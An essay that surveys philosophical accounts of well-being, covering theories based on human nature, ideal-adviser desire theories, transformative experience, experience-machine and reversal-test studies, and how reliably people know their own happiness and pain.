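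Von Kriegstein argues that revising the account is legitimate for someone who already has independent reasons to accept the basic principle, but not for someone whose main argument is that the theory produces a plausible list of goods. The list is bound to look plausible if we keep adjusting the theory until it does. He also cites the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who doubts that we would ever change our considered judgements about well-being to fit a theory of human nature, however good the theory.

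If Dorsey is right, we can't use human nature to correct a fashion that has already shaped our considered judgements. A society of warriors, for example, might adopt perfectionism. Its philosophers would notice that aggression appears in every known human population and explains much of human history, so they would count it as more central to human nature than gentleness. Their theory would then support the life they already admired. Aristotle made a similar mistake when he took women, slaves and craftsmen to be naturally unfit for the best life. We could criticise the warriors for ignoring how much human beings depend on care, but they would reply that we had picked the facts we like.

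The appeal to human nature still has some use, because facts can overturn some claims about what people can do. If a philosopher claims that girls by nature can't learn mathematics, girls who do well at it refute him. Such facts help much less in deciding which of our abilities matter.

### Conflicting motives and natural selection

Williams had another doubt, which would remain even if we agreed on a list. Aristotle believed that a certain kind of ethical and political life would develop human capacities fully and harmoniously. Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that we no longer have reason to believe this. He later wrote that human beings are "to some degree a mess". He thought our symbolic and cultural capacities developed so fast that no way of life is likely to satisfy us completely.

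In *The Concept of a Good Life*, Haybron (2020) attributes a similar thought to Andreas, a fictional guitar maker who is dying at seventy-four and wondering whether his life was good. Andreas made superb instruments, but he was usually irritable and worried, and his work was hard on his family. After reading Aristotle, he decides the theory is too elegant. He thinks the human mind is a "kluge", a clumsy assembly of whatever parts came to hand, and that people want love, leisure, milkshakes, fairness and revenge with no single aim behind them. Haybron finds this reaction understandable but says it isn't his own view.

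The argument isn't strong as it stands, because the human body is also an assembly of parts with different evolutionary histories, and doctors can still tell a healthy one from a sick one. But conflict between motives is still a problem for anyone who wants to derive how to live from human nature. Andreas could have built merely excellent guitars for a larger firm and had a happier life, and he suspects that neither choice was better. Haybron's own criticism is that Aristotle's theory obscures this kind of choice. Because *eudaimonia* is supposed to include everything that matters in a life, an Aristotelian can't easily say that Andreas gave up some of his own well-being for the sake of excellence, which seems to be what he did.

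Hursthouse did not claim to refute Williams's doubt. She replied that our failures to live well together may come from our vices and circumstances rather than our nature, and that ethical life depends on the hope that we can do better. Her reply gives us a reason to keep trying, but no evidence that a harmonious life exists. A more modest Aristotelian need not claim that such a life exists. Even if human nature gives people conflicting drives, some lives may still satisfy none of them.

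Natural selection raises a different difficulty, because it favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they make the animal's life better. Suppose that one of our ancestors panicked at a hundred harmless rustles in the grass and escaped one snake, while a calmer relative lived more pleasantly until a snake bit him, and that the anxious one left more children. A tendency to needless fear could then be part of human nature and work as it evolved to, even though a person might be better off without it.

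Foot and Thompson would reply that by a feature's function they mean the part it plays in how members of the species live now, not how it helped their ancestors to reproduce. Hursthouse can add that needless fear serves survival at the expense of freedom from pain, so her standard doesn't simply approve of it. The reply also helps with an objection from the philosopher of biology David Hull. He argued in 1986 that species are changing populations and that we shouldn't expect any important trait to be universal among human beings, but statements like Thompson's don't require universal traits.

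But if neither evolutionary history nor a count of individuals settles what belongs to the human way of life, we need another way to find out. Thompson suggests that we know our own form of life partly from the inside, because we are living it. That may be true of breathing or wanting company. We have much less reason to trust this inside knowledge about ambition or the wish for a large house, since desires that come from habit or fashion can also feel natural to us.

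### Which mistakes human nature can reveal

Arguments from human nature are most useful when someone has a severe loss and doesn't notice it. Suppose a girl's parents feed her well and treat her gently, but keep her in one room and never let her hear anyone speak. She never learns a language, and she doesn't miss it because she doesn't know that languages exist. A hedonist would have to show that she has lost pleasure, and a desire theorist would have to ask what she would want if she knew more. Someone arguing from human nature can point to the loss itself, because human beings live by talking to one another and she can't. Aristotle, Hursthouse and Hurka would all have grounds to say that her life is going badly, even if she is calm.

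Illiteracy is a less clear case. People lived without writing for most of human history, so it is hard to claim that someone who can't read is defective in Thompson's sense. Hurka can reply that reading greatly extends what a person can know. Both start from human nature, but only Hurka's theory gives a direct reason to build a school in a village where nobody misses reading.

Even the case against isolation depends on which capacities we include. We hardly need a theory of human nature to see that solitary confinement is bad for most prisoners, because they suffer. A hermit who enjoys his solitude is a better test. He can keep fit, learn a great deal and carry out elaborate plans, so it isn't obvious that he lacks anything on Hurka's list. *Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism*, which defends a version of perfectionism based on Thomas Aquinas, adds our social and emotional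 powers, and by that standard he is missing something important. Children need other people to survive and learn to speak, which is a good reason to count sociability as central to human nature, but a weaker reason to think that a hermit of fifty is making a mistake.

Aristotle would prefer a scholar's life to a farmer's, even if both had enough to live on, were in good health and liked their work. In Book X he ranks contemplation above every other activity, partly because people value it for its own sake. The philosopher Joseph Moore (2020), in *Why Virtuous Activity Doesn’t Constitute Flourishing*, sees why someone looking for an ultimate aim might choose contemplation. Courage and generosity mostly correct things that have gone wrong, and it would be perverse to hope for a famine so that one could be generous. Intellectual activity is worthwhile without any misfortune. But Moore argues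 that it can't be the ultimate aim for everyone, because many people have no interest in it and nobody would grow food if everyone spent their lives on it.

The need for food is a reason for some people to farm, but it doesn't show that farming is as good for the farmer as study is for the scholar. Moore's point about interest is stronger. He thinks it would be arrogant to tell people who care about family life, sport or making things that they would be better off studying. In his view, people flourish by succeeding at activities that they value and that are worth valuing, so the scholar and the farmer can both flourish. But Moore doesn't say what makes an activity worth valuing, and most readers already accept his examples, such as raising children and practising crafts. His account would not help a reader who suspected that one of these was only a custom.

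Hurka's theory doesn't give a clear answer either. The scholar probably has more true beliefs that are connected in complex ways. The farmer has to plan years ahead for soil, weather, prices and machinery, and she uses her body more. To rank the two lives, we would have to decide how much theoretical rationality counts against practical rationality and physical capacity, and we can't work that out from the fact that all three are essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the answer may also vary with a person's temperament and talents.

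If flourishing consists in exercising human capacities, it is also hard to explain why success matters. Suppose hail destroys the farmer's crop, and a forged document leads the scholar to a reasonable but false conclusion. Von Kriegstein argues that people in such cases exercise their capacities as fully as if they had succeeded. But most of us think that a harvest is better than a well-planned failure, and that knowledge is better than a reasonable mistake. If so, part of what makes these lives good lies outside the exercise of human capacities.

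The lawyer is in a similar position. She uses her reason all day, so nobody could condemn her job the way they would condemn life in a locked room. Human nature gives her grounds to worry that she no longer sees her friends, but she can't work out from it whether one dinner a month is enough, or whether she would live better at a firm where everyone went home at five.

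## What people would choose if fully informed

The lawyer might be able to tell us whether she would live better at a firm where everyone went home at five, if she knew enough about both firms. Many desire theorists think a person's good consists in whatever she would want if she were free of ignorance and confusion.

Loeb (1995), who rejects the view, traces its appeal to two intuitions. One is that nothing can be good for a person unless it connects somehow with what moves her. The other is that our desires improve as we understand the facts better. If both are right, the standard for the lawyer's good comes from her own desires rather than from an expert on human nature, and she can still fail to meet it.

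### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person repeatedly calls to mind the facts relevant to one of her desires, as vividly as she can and at times when they could affect her. Nobody praises, blames or rewards her while she does it. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades.

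Brandt expected the procedure to weaken desires that rest on false beliefs, and also those that people absorb from their parents or culture and would never have formed through direct experience. Suppose the lawyer recoils from a less prestigious job only because her parents spoke of such jobs with contempt. Her aversion should weaken if she keeps picturing what the work is really like, but it may not. Brandt accepted that some desires are too deep for any amount of information to change, and he counted those as rational too. The procedure can also remove harmless desires. A woman who vividly rehearses every way a car can crash might stop wanting to drive to her sister's house, even though she has learned nothing new about the risk.

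Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, acknowledges a debt to Brandt but asks a different question. He imagines an ideal adviser for an actual person, A. The adviser, A+, is a version of A who reasons perfectly about means and ends, has unlimited powers of imagination, and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's place. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because their needs may differ. For example, A may badly need information that A+ already has.

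Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows both, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton adds that facts about Lonnie's body and situation, rather than the recommendation from Lonnie-Plus, make the fluids good for him. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus recommends them.

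Real people have no such adviser, but Railton thinks that trial and error can partly make up for this. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels terrible. Later he happens to buy some 7-Up, feels better, and after a few more trips wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. If people learn about their interests this way, they should usually judge their own good better than outsiders can, and agree most about needs they all share. Railton doesn't claim the process is reliable, since he thinks people often live out a normal life without ever noticing some of their most basic interests. Culture lets us learn from other people's mistakes, but it can also teach us to want things that are bad for us.

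The contented lawyer's adviser would know how evenings at the five o'clock firm would feel by the second year, which cases the lawyer would miss and which friends would still come to dinner. She would know whether the lawyer would grow equally content there, in which case the lawyer's present contentment is no reason to stay. She would also know whether much shorter hours would suit the lawyer, even though the experiment with a sixty-hour week failed. So Railton's test could expose both habit and a local optimum, if such a firm is hiring. If no such firm exists, the adviser has to take the lawyer's circumstances as they are, and may well want her to stay where she is. That advice wouldn't show whether the whole profession would be better off with shorter hours.

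A class norm is harder to expose. The adviser knows that the lawyer values high position because her family did, but people often still want something after they learn where the wish came from. If the lawyer wants high standing for its own sake, and would still want it knowing everything, Railton has to say it is good for her, and he accepts results like this. He suggests that some people may be made so that unappealing things are essential to their flourishing, and that we should criticise those things as cruel or philistine rather than deny that they are good for anyone.

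### Whether one adviser can judge many lives

Lonnie's adviser only has to compare two drinks, but the lawyer's adviser may have to compare whole lives. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) gives examples such as choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Whichever life we choose, we will probably come to value what it contains.

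Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* argued that no adviser could make such comparisons properly. To judge a life, she must know what it is like to live it. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's paper, describes the two ways she might learn this by living the lives herself.

The adviser could live the different lives one after another and remember them all. But if she arrives at a monastery after lifetimes as a surgeon and a nightclub singer, she won't experience it as a monk who grew up there does, because part of what his life is like is having known nothing else.

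She could also forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then know the monastery as the monk knows it. But as a monk she may have thought singing in nightclubs frivolous, and as a singer she may have thought the monastery a waste of a life. Sobel sees no reason to expect these verdicts to agree, and no obvious way to combine them if they don't. In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), he suggests that we can value things as we do partly because of the limitations the theory removes.

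Rosati reached a similar conclusion. In his review of her paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined obtuseness. Appreciating each life normally takes a certain character. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she might have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

Rosati also doubted that the adviser could speak for the person she advises. Suppose a tactless man keeps pointing out his friends' faults. His adviser needs empathy, which he lacks, to understand how this affects them. Once she has it, she may want him to be kinder, but he may not see why the wishes of someone so unlike him should matter. Norlin compares him to a man who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order the chocolate pie.

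Defenders have several replies. One comes from Beaulieu (1997), who argues in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the tactless man already wishes he were a better friend, his adviser's recommendation appeals to something he wants. This is a good reply for people who have such ideals, but not for a man who is happy to be tactless.

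Others limit what the adviser knows or can recommend. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require the adviser to know everything, and that we could require her to know only as much as the actual person is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an adviser can't reasonably want me to want something it would be irrational for me to want, so what she can recommend depends on what she could reliably convey to me.

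This makes the theory more realistic but weaker in the cases where a critic of contentment most needs it. The girl who grew up without language has lost something enormous, but an adviser could convey almost nothing about it to her. The modest version works better for the lawyer, who could understand nearly everything about the other firm if she looked into it.

It may also be a mistake to try to rank every pair of lives. In a 2006 thesis that Gwern discusses, Stephen Campbell had the adviser compare lives two at a time and accepted that the ranking would be rough. We could go further and use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. The monk could have many possible advisers, who have sampled the same lives in different orders. If all of them would want him to have a painful tooth out, having it out is better for him. If half would keep him in the monastery and half would have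 him leave to become a gardener, we leave those two lives unranked. Railton allowed that several lives might be equally good for someone. He also hoped that the order in which the adviser learned things would not matter in the end, but admitted that this was "a big 'if'".

Gwern also quotes a different objection, from David Enoch (2005). We check a watch's battery because we want the watch to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to check the battery. Similarly, if a person's wants make things good for her, it is unclear why we should correct them first. Railton can reply that facts about the person make things good for her, and that the adviser only helps to identify those facts. But he still chooses the facts by asking what an informed person would want, so he needs some reason to trust informed wants more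 than ignorant ones. A natural answer is that informed wants lead to more satisfying lives, but then satisfaction seems to be what matters.

### Experiences that change the chooser

Even if an ideal adviser could reach a verdict, the lawyer can't consult her. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some of the largest decisions, people can't work out the answer in advance either. Suppose you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but that you can't understand what it is like until you try. You can't be confident you would enjoy it, and you can't change back.

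Villiger, in *Transformative Experience*, distinguishes two changes that make such cases difficult. The experience teaches you something you could not have learned without it, and it radically alters your point of view. Paul thinks having a first child can do both. When people make an ordinary decision, they estimate how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, says that when the choice is about a transformative experience, this calculation is missing the value of having it.

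We could ask people who have done it. John Stuart Mill similarly proposed that those who know two pleasures should decide which is better. Their reports are evidence, but the experience may have changed their standards. If becoming a vampire makes everyone love being one, the vampires' enthusiasm resembles the contentment of the man who took the billionaire's pill. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience partly to find out what it is like and who they will become. That may be a good reason to have a child or join a monastery, but it doesn't show which life will go better.

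A defender of Railton can point out that his adviser already knows what it is like to be a vampire. We don't, which makes it hard for us to work out her advice, but that doesn't show she has none to give. The change in values is a harder problem for Railton. You may dread drinking blood now but love it once you become a vampire, and his theory needs a way to decide how much each attitude counts.

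*Who are you?*, a reply to Paul, questions why her problem should concern us so much. It challenges the ideal behind the problem, in which a rational person plans her life and realises herself according to the plan. A more practical reason not to despair is that people can learn many facts about an unfamiliar life without living it. The lawyer may be unable to imagine being a beekeeper, but she can find out whether local beekeepers can pay their rent, how often they see their friends, and how many gave up within three years. That may be enough to rule out beekeeping, or to make it worth trying for a summer.

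### The experience machine in reverse

Philosophers often test ideas about well-being by asking what people would choose in an imaginary case, such as Nozick's experience machine. In the original version, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), you choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library and live through them while floating in a tank, believing they are real. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay outside for their sake.

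Most people refuse Nozick's offer to plug into an experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of participants turned down the original version in one study, and 71 per cent turned down a shorter version in another. Many philosophers took this reaction as strong evidence against hedonism. But plugging in also means leaving the only life they know, so people may refuse because of status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the present one.

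De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tried to separate the two explanations by reversing the offer. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine by mistake, and to choose between staying connected and returning to reality. He divided them into three groups of 24 and told each group something different about their real lives.

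| Real life outside the machine | Stay connected | Disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 46% | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If contact with reality mattered most to people, large majorities should have disconnected in every group. If only pleasure mattered, we might expect nearly everyone in the third group to choose life as a millionaire in Monaco, although some may have doubted that it would be more enjoyable. De Brigard argued that status quo bias explains both these answers and the usual refusal to plug in. In a follow-up, he also told participants that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and nearly six in ten chose to stay connected.

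These groups were small. The gap between 54 and 50 per cent is one student, and the difference between the follow-up and the first group could easily be chance. The results also give Nozick some support, because more than half of the first group were willing to give up everything familiar with no promise of a more pleasant life. Curiosity might explain some of that, but neither pleasure nor status quo bias seems to explain it on its own.

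In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) changed Nozick's scenario in stages to see how much each feature mattered. Removing distractions, such as the worry that the machine might break down, lowered the share of participants choosing reality over the machine by 16 percentage points. The share fell by another 12 points when participants judged what was best for a stranger instead of choosing for themselves. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither option was his status quo. The share fell by 12 more points, to about 44 per cent.

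Status quo bias directly accounts for less than a third of the 40-point drop in the majority that sided with Nozick. Some of the other changes to the scenario may also have reduced this bias, since people are probably less attached to a stranger's way of life than to their own. Weijers concluded that his final scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to well-being. The even split does count against the claim that the answer is obvious.

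People's choices also depend on the technology. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, compared the machine with two pills, one that produces pleasant experiences and one that improves a person's overall functioning. About half of participants would take the experience pill, far more than would enter the machine, and most would take the functioning pill. A pill lets people keep their homes and friends. Basil Smith had suggested in 2011 that reactions to the machine depend on specific losses like these, particularly the loss of relationships. If he is right, the apparent bias towards the familiar may partly be loyalty to particular people, which need not be irrational.

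De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that risk aversion may influence these choices. He also points to users of Second Life, an online virtual world, who find meaning in simulated experiences. But they can log off when they want, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would choose to live in a simulation permanently.

### The reversal tests

De Brigard could reverse Nozick's offer because there were only two options. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, devised a method for cases where we could have more or less of something. They were interested in whether people object to increasing human intelligence only because they are used to its present level, but the method also works for length of life or hours of work. It has three steps:

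1. Someone claims that increasing a certain quantity would make things worse overall.
2. We ask whether decreasing it would be better.
3. If they say that this would be worse too, we ask them to explain why the present level is the best one available.

Some people say that everyone living healthily to 150 would be bad, but few of them think that everyone dying at 50 would be good. They are therefore claiming that present lifespans are about right. Bostrom and Ord reason that this would be a remarkable coincidence, because a quantity could take many values and few of them are better than the values on either side.

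The test only requires an explanation, and sometimes there is a good one. Both a rise and a fall of five degrees in body temperature would be dangerous, because our organs evolved to work within a narrow range. The change itself can also be more trouble than the new level is worth, or carry risks that we can't estimate. But people who dislike a change can nearly always think of a drawback or a risk, and status quo bias may lead them to exaggerate it.

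Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test to check such explanations. It has four steps, which they illustrate with intelligence:

1. Imagine that something outside our control threatens to move the quantity in one direction. A chemical in the water supply, say, is about to make everyone less intelligent.
2. Ask whether we should intervene to keep the present level. Suppose a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would probably accept it.
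3. Now imagine that the chemical is disappearing by itself. If we do nothing, everyone will become more intelligent than they were at the start.
4. Ask whether we should undo the intervention, for instance by putting some of the chemical back in the water.

Hardly anyone would poison the water to keep intelligence where it was. If that is right, most people seem to think higher intelligence would be better and the therapy was worth its costs and risks. This is a strong reason to favour the therapy even if the water had never been contaminated.

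The lawyer can apply the same method to her free time. Suppose she turns down an assistant who would save her ten hours a week, saying that training him would be a nuisance and that she has all the evenings she needs. Then a new reporting rule would add ten hours to her week, and she hires him to protect the few evenings she has. A year later the rule is abolished. If she would not dismiss him to return to her old seventy hours, her original refusal probably owed more to habit than to a view about how much leisure is good for her. But by then she has already trained him, so the comparison works only if she also thinks the extra evenings would have justified the trouble of training him at the start.

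The method has other limits. The online encyclopedia article *Reversal test* describes the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's objection that we can't treat human beings as sets of quantities to adjust one at a time. This matters when quantities depend on each other, as a lawyer's hours depend on her clients and colleagues. We also can't reverse every choice, since a religious life isn't simply more or less of a secular one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we may have reason to keep a valuable thing because it already exists, even if we could replace it with something slightly better. It would be odd to call this a bias when people feel it about their friends.

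A person can also pass the test while stuck at a local optimum. The lawyer can explain why neither sixty nor eighty hours a week would suit her at her present firm, but she can pass without considering a firm where everyone goes home at five.

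## How well people know their own suffering, happiness and flourishing

We could also ask the lawyer how she is. If she has a headache, she can say so at once, and she can probably tell us whether she has been in a good mood this week. Many philosophers would trust her less if she said her life was going very well, because they think people are more often wrong about whether they are flourishing than about their pain or mood. Others reply that people misread and misremember their feelings too, and that hardly anyone else is better placed to judge their lives.

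The dispute affects what we should aim at. If people know when they are suffering but often don't know whether they are flourishing, a government that works on suffering can at least ask them whether it has succeeded. That advantage would be separate from Popper's point that people agree more easily about evils.

### Why flourishing seems harder to judge

In 1994 the American philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies content, believing that his wife and children love him, his town respects him and his company is sound. In fact his wife has been unfaithful, his children are nice to him so that they can borrow the car, his neighbours pretend to respect him because he gives to charity, and his partner is stealing from the firm. The man really did enjoy his evenings at home, and he knew it. But if flourishing includes being loved and respected, he was wrong to think he was flourishing,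 and he couldn't have found that out by examining his feelings. A hedonist will deny that the deception harmed him. Kagan suggested that the man's life went badly even if the man himself was not, strictly speaking, badly off.

Flourishing also covers a whole life. Aristotle thought the Athenian statesman Solon went too far in saying that we should call no one *eudaimon* until he is dead, but agreed that great misfortunes could spoil a life that had gone well until old age. A woman who says at forty that she is flourishing is therefore partly guessing about her future, which she needn't do to report a headache. She may also be comparing her life with others she has never tried, as the lawyer would be if she said that no other firm would suit her better. This is less of a problem than it seems, because someone can flourish in one life even if she would do still better in another.

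Tooming and Miyazono (2023), in *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, give a more general reason to expect mistakes. They use the philosopher Quassim Cassam's distinction between trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe it is raining, and substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you are generous or that a change of career would make you happy. They argue that the most substantial self-knowledge is hard to get because it requires evidence about how we would feel in situations we haven't yet experienced. For example, Katherine decides, after careful thought, that she values having another child. After her daughter is born, she feels disappointed and torn. Tooming and Miyazono infer that she valued the prospect only superficially, or not at all.

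That inference is open to doubt. Months of bad sleep might make anyone feel torn, and the birth may have changed what Katherine values. The other main example is more convincing. Anna is an efficient, hard-working graduate who believes she will make a good administrator. She turns out to be so jealous of colleagues who win promotion that she can't concentrate, and she leaves after a year. If suitable work is part of flourishing, people need to know such things about themselves, which is harder than knowing whether they have a headache.

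But some facts outside the mind are easy to check. John Stuart Mill thought that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own circumstances, as well as their own feelings, far better than anyone else can. People rarely make mistakes about whether they can read, have a job or saw their sister last month. If they do, someone else can correct them, whereas nobody else can look directly at their mood. So people can be wrong about their flourishing in more ways than about their mood, but some of the mistakes are easier to find.

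### How far people can misread their feelings

Some psychologists have assumed that people can't be wrong about their own happiness. Skidelsky, in *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, quotes a textbook by Michael Argyle: "If people say they are happy then they are happy." If Argyle were right, people could be wrong about whether they are flourishing but not about whether they are happy.

In *Affective Ignorance*, Jäger (2009) separates several claims that philosophers have made about emotions. One is that a person who has an emotion always believes that she has it. Another is that she is always right when she believes she has one. A more modest claim, first-person authority, allows for mistakes but holds that we should normally trust a person's sincere report of her own state of mind over anyone else's. Jäger rejects all three. He retells a story about O'Reilly, who becomes heated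 in a curriculum meeting and doesn't realize he was angry until his colleagues mention it. This is a good counterexample to the first claim. It is less effective against first-person authority, because that claim is only about whose report we should normally trust, and we are confident that O'Reilly was mistaken partly because he says so himself.

Skidelsky accepts that people can't doubt their own pain, but he gives three reasons why they can be wrong about their happiness. First, calling someone happy usually means saying how she tends to feel, and people often mistake a passing feeling for a lasting one. In Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Olga is acutely unhappy when her fiancé dies, but she is cheerful by nature and soon recovers. Second, happiness depends on beliefs, which can be insincere. A man on a positive thinking course might repeat that he is getting better every day until he rates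 his happiness at eight out of ten, although in sober moments he knows that his life isn't improving. Third, happiness shows in what people do, so we may doubt a woman who calls herself happy if nothing in her behaviour suggests it.

Olga was right about how she felt that week, and would have been wrong only if she had thought the feeling would last. People make the same kind of mistake when they judge a whole life by its present state. The more our definition of happiness includes lasting tendencies, the more it raises the same difficulties as flourishing.

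In *Do we know how happy we are?*, Haybron argues that people may also be badly wrong about how they feel now, which he calls "affective ignorance". A mood such as anxiety can affect the quality of everything a person experiences even when she can't detect it, much as someone may notice the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops. He claims only that widespread, serious errors of this kind are a real possibility.

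Jäger describes an experiment that supports his view. Experienced office workers spent three hours in a simulated office, some with low-level noise and some in quiet. Those in the noisy office showed more physiological and behavioural signs of stress, but both groups gave similar answers about how tense, worried or relaxed they felt. In other experiments, psychologists selected people who scored low on an anxiety questionnaire but claimed to behave unrealistically well, for example by never hesitating to help someone in trouble. When these people watched film of industrial accidents or read disturbing phrases, they reported little or no distress, but their heart rates, facial expressions and other reactions changed at least as much as other people's.

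A sceptic can reply that a fast heartbeat isn't a bad feeling, and that the office workers may have been making more effort without feeling worse. Jäger answers that people who described themselves as anxious showed the same reactions, so the sceptic has to explain what else these reactions could be. This is a reasonable argument that the others had the emotion of anxiety, since Jäger doesn't think an emotion is just a feeling. It is weaker evidence that they felt bad without knowing it. It also bears less on suffering than on happiness, because suffering is something a person wants to end, and it is hard to see how she could want to end a state she was entirely unaware of.

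According to Skidelsky, Haybron still defends surveys of large groups, because individual errors can cancel out. But they cancel out only if about as many people overrate their happiness as underrate it. If most people in a city have stopped noticing how much the traffic wears on them, a larger sample won't remove the error.

Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, is more pessimistic. He argues that people make gross errors about their current conscious experience even when they reflect at length in good conditions. For example, many people assume that they see a wide area clearly. If they stare straight ahead while a friend slowly moves a playing card in from the edge of their vision, they are usually surprised by how close to the centre it must come before they can name it. He also asks whether emotional experience is entirely bodily and whether all joy shares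 a distinctive feeling, questions that most of us can't answer confidently.

But we can know that we are joyful without being able to answer such questions, just as we can recognise a friend without being able to describe her nose. Some philosophers also hold that we are aware of an emotion before we classify it. If so, many mistakes may arise only when we try to name the emotion. A nervous speaker who calls herself excited may be perfectly aware of the feeling but misname it. This partly defends introspection, but it doesn't help surveys much, because they record the words people choose.

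The psychologist Jonathan Schooler distinguishes having an experience from noticing that one is having it. He and his colleagues asked people to press a button whenever they caught their minds wandering as they read. On average, readers caught themselves about five times in 45 minutes. The researchers also interrupted them at intervals, and in more than 11 per cent of these checks a reader's mind had wandered unnoticed. Schooler suggests that pleasure can escape notice in the same way. A climber absorbed in a difficult route may be too busy to think about whether she is enjoying it, though she will readily say afterwards that she did.

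This kind of ignorance disappears as soon as someone asks the climber a question. Schooler thinks that people can also get the answer wrong, particularly if they think hard about it. He and Timothy Wilson had people taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of those who just tasted them agreed fairly well with experts' ratings, but the ratings of those who first listed their reasons hardly agreed at all. Disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't necessarily a mistake. In a later study by Wilson and others, people chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it two weeks later. The analysis may have hidden their real preferences from them or temporarily changed those preferences. Either explanation counts against the hope that people will judge their flourishing correctly if they reflect on it, although reflecting for a few minutes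 on a poster is very different from thinking for years about a marriage.

### Remembering pain

A report about last week depends on memory as well as introspection. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths. The viewers rated their feelings during each clip and gave an overall rating afterwards. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) reports that in several experiments of this kind, a weighted average of the strongest feeling and the final one predicted the overall rating well. Whether people saw a short version or one three times as long made no separate difference.

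Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman then studied medical patients, including 154 who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Patients whose pain was worse at its peak, or in the last three minutes, tended to remember more total pain. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman followed this up with a randomised trial of 682 patients (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003). Half had the normal procedure. For the rest, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which hurts less than the earlier part of the procedure. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute, and when the drugs had worn off they marked their total discomfort on a ten-centimetre line.

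| | Normal procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Peak recorded pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Recorded pain in last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered total discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Patients in the extended group remembered about a tenth less discomfort. Average pain multiplied by length was about 99 for the normal group and 97 for the extended one, so the two groups went through roughly the same amount of pain. The clearest difference was in how it ended. The result therefore doesn't prove that patients will prefer more pain to less, although people sometimes retell it that way. Over the following years, 53 per cent of the extended group and 48 per cent of the normal group came back for another colonoscopy. That gap could be due to chance, although it became clearer when the researchers adjusted for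 medical history.

Patients' memories partly matched the pain they had recorded. Remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with final pain and only 0.10 with the length of the procedure. Patients were rating *total* discomfort, so length should have counted for more. But the scale ran from "no discomfort" to "awful discomfort", which may have led people to report how bad the pain was rather than how much of it there was. Nearly nine in ten patients had also taken midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, though length predicted memory no better among the few who had no anaesthetic.

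If people neglect duration when they look back over a life, they may give too little weight to ten lonely years that ended in a happy marriage. But it is less clear that this would be a mistake. Someone may reasonably think that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same amount of good feeling. We can correct a patient's memory against the minute-by-minute record because she was trying to report its total, but someone judging her life may not be trying to report a total.

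### Predicting feelings

In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. They compared the answers with reports from former assistant professors who had already had their tenure decisions. The first group expected that being denied tenure would make them much less happy for years, but those who had been denied it were not much less happy than those who had got it. Since the researchers compared different people, they couldn't check any single professor's prediction.

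Tooming and Miyazono describe two common explanations for such errors: people focus on the event and forget everything else that will be going on in their lives, and they underestimate how well they will cope. Tooming and Miyazono also report an objection by Linda Levine and colleagues. Someone who predicts how she will feel if she loses tenure may be thinking of her feelings *about* losing it. If a researcher later asks how happy she is in general, that is a different question, and her answer can differ from her prediction even if the prediction was right.

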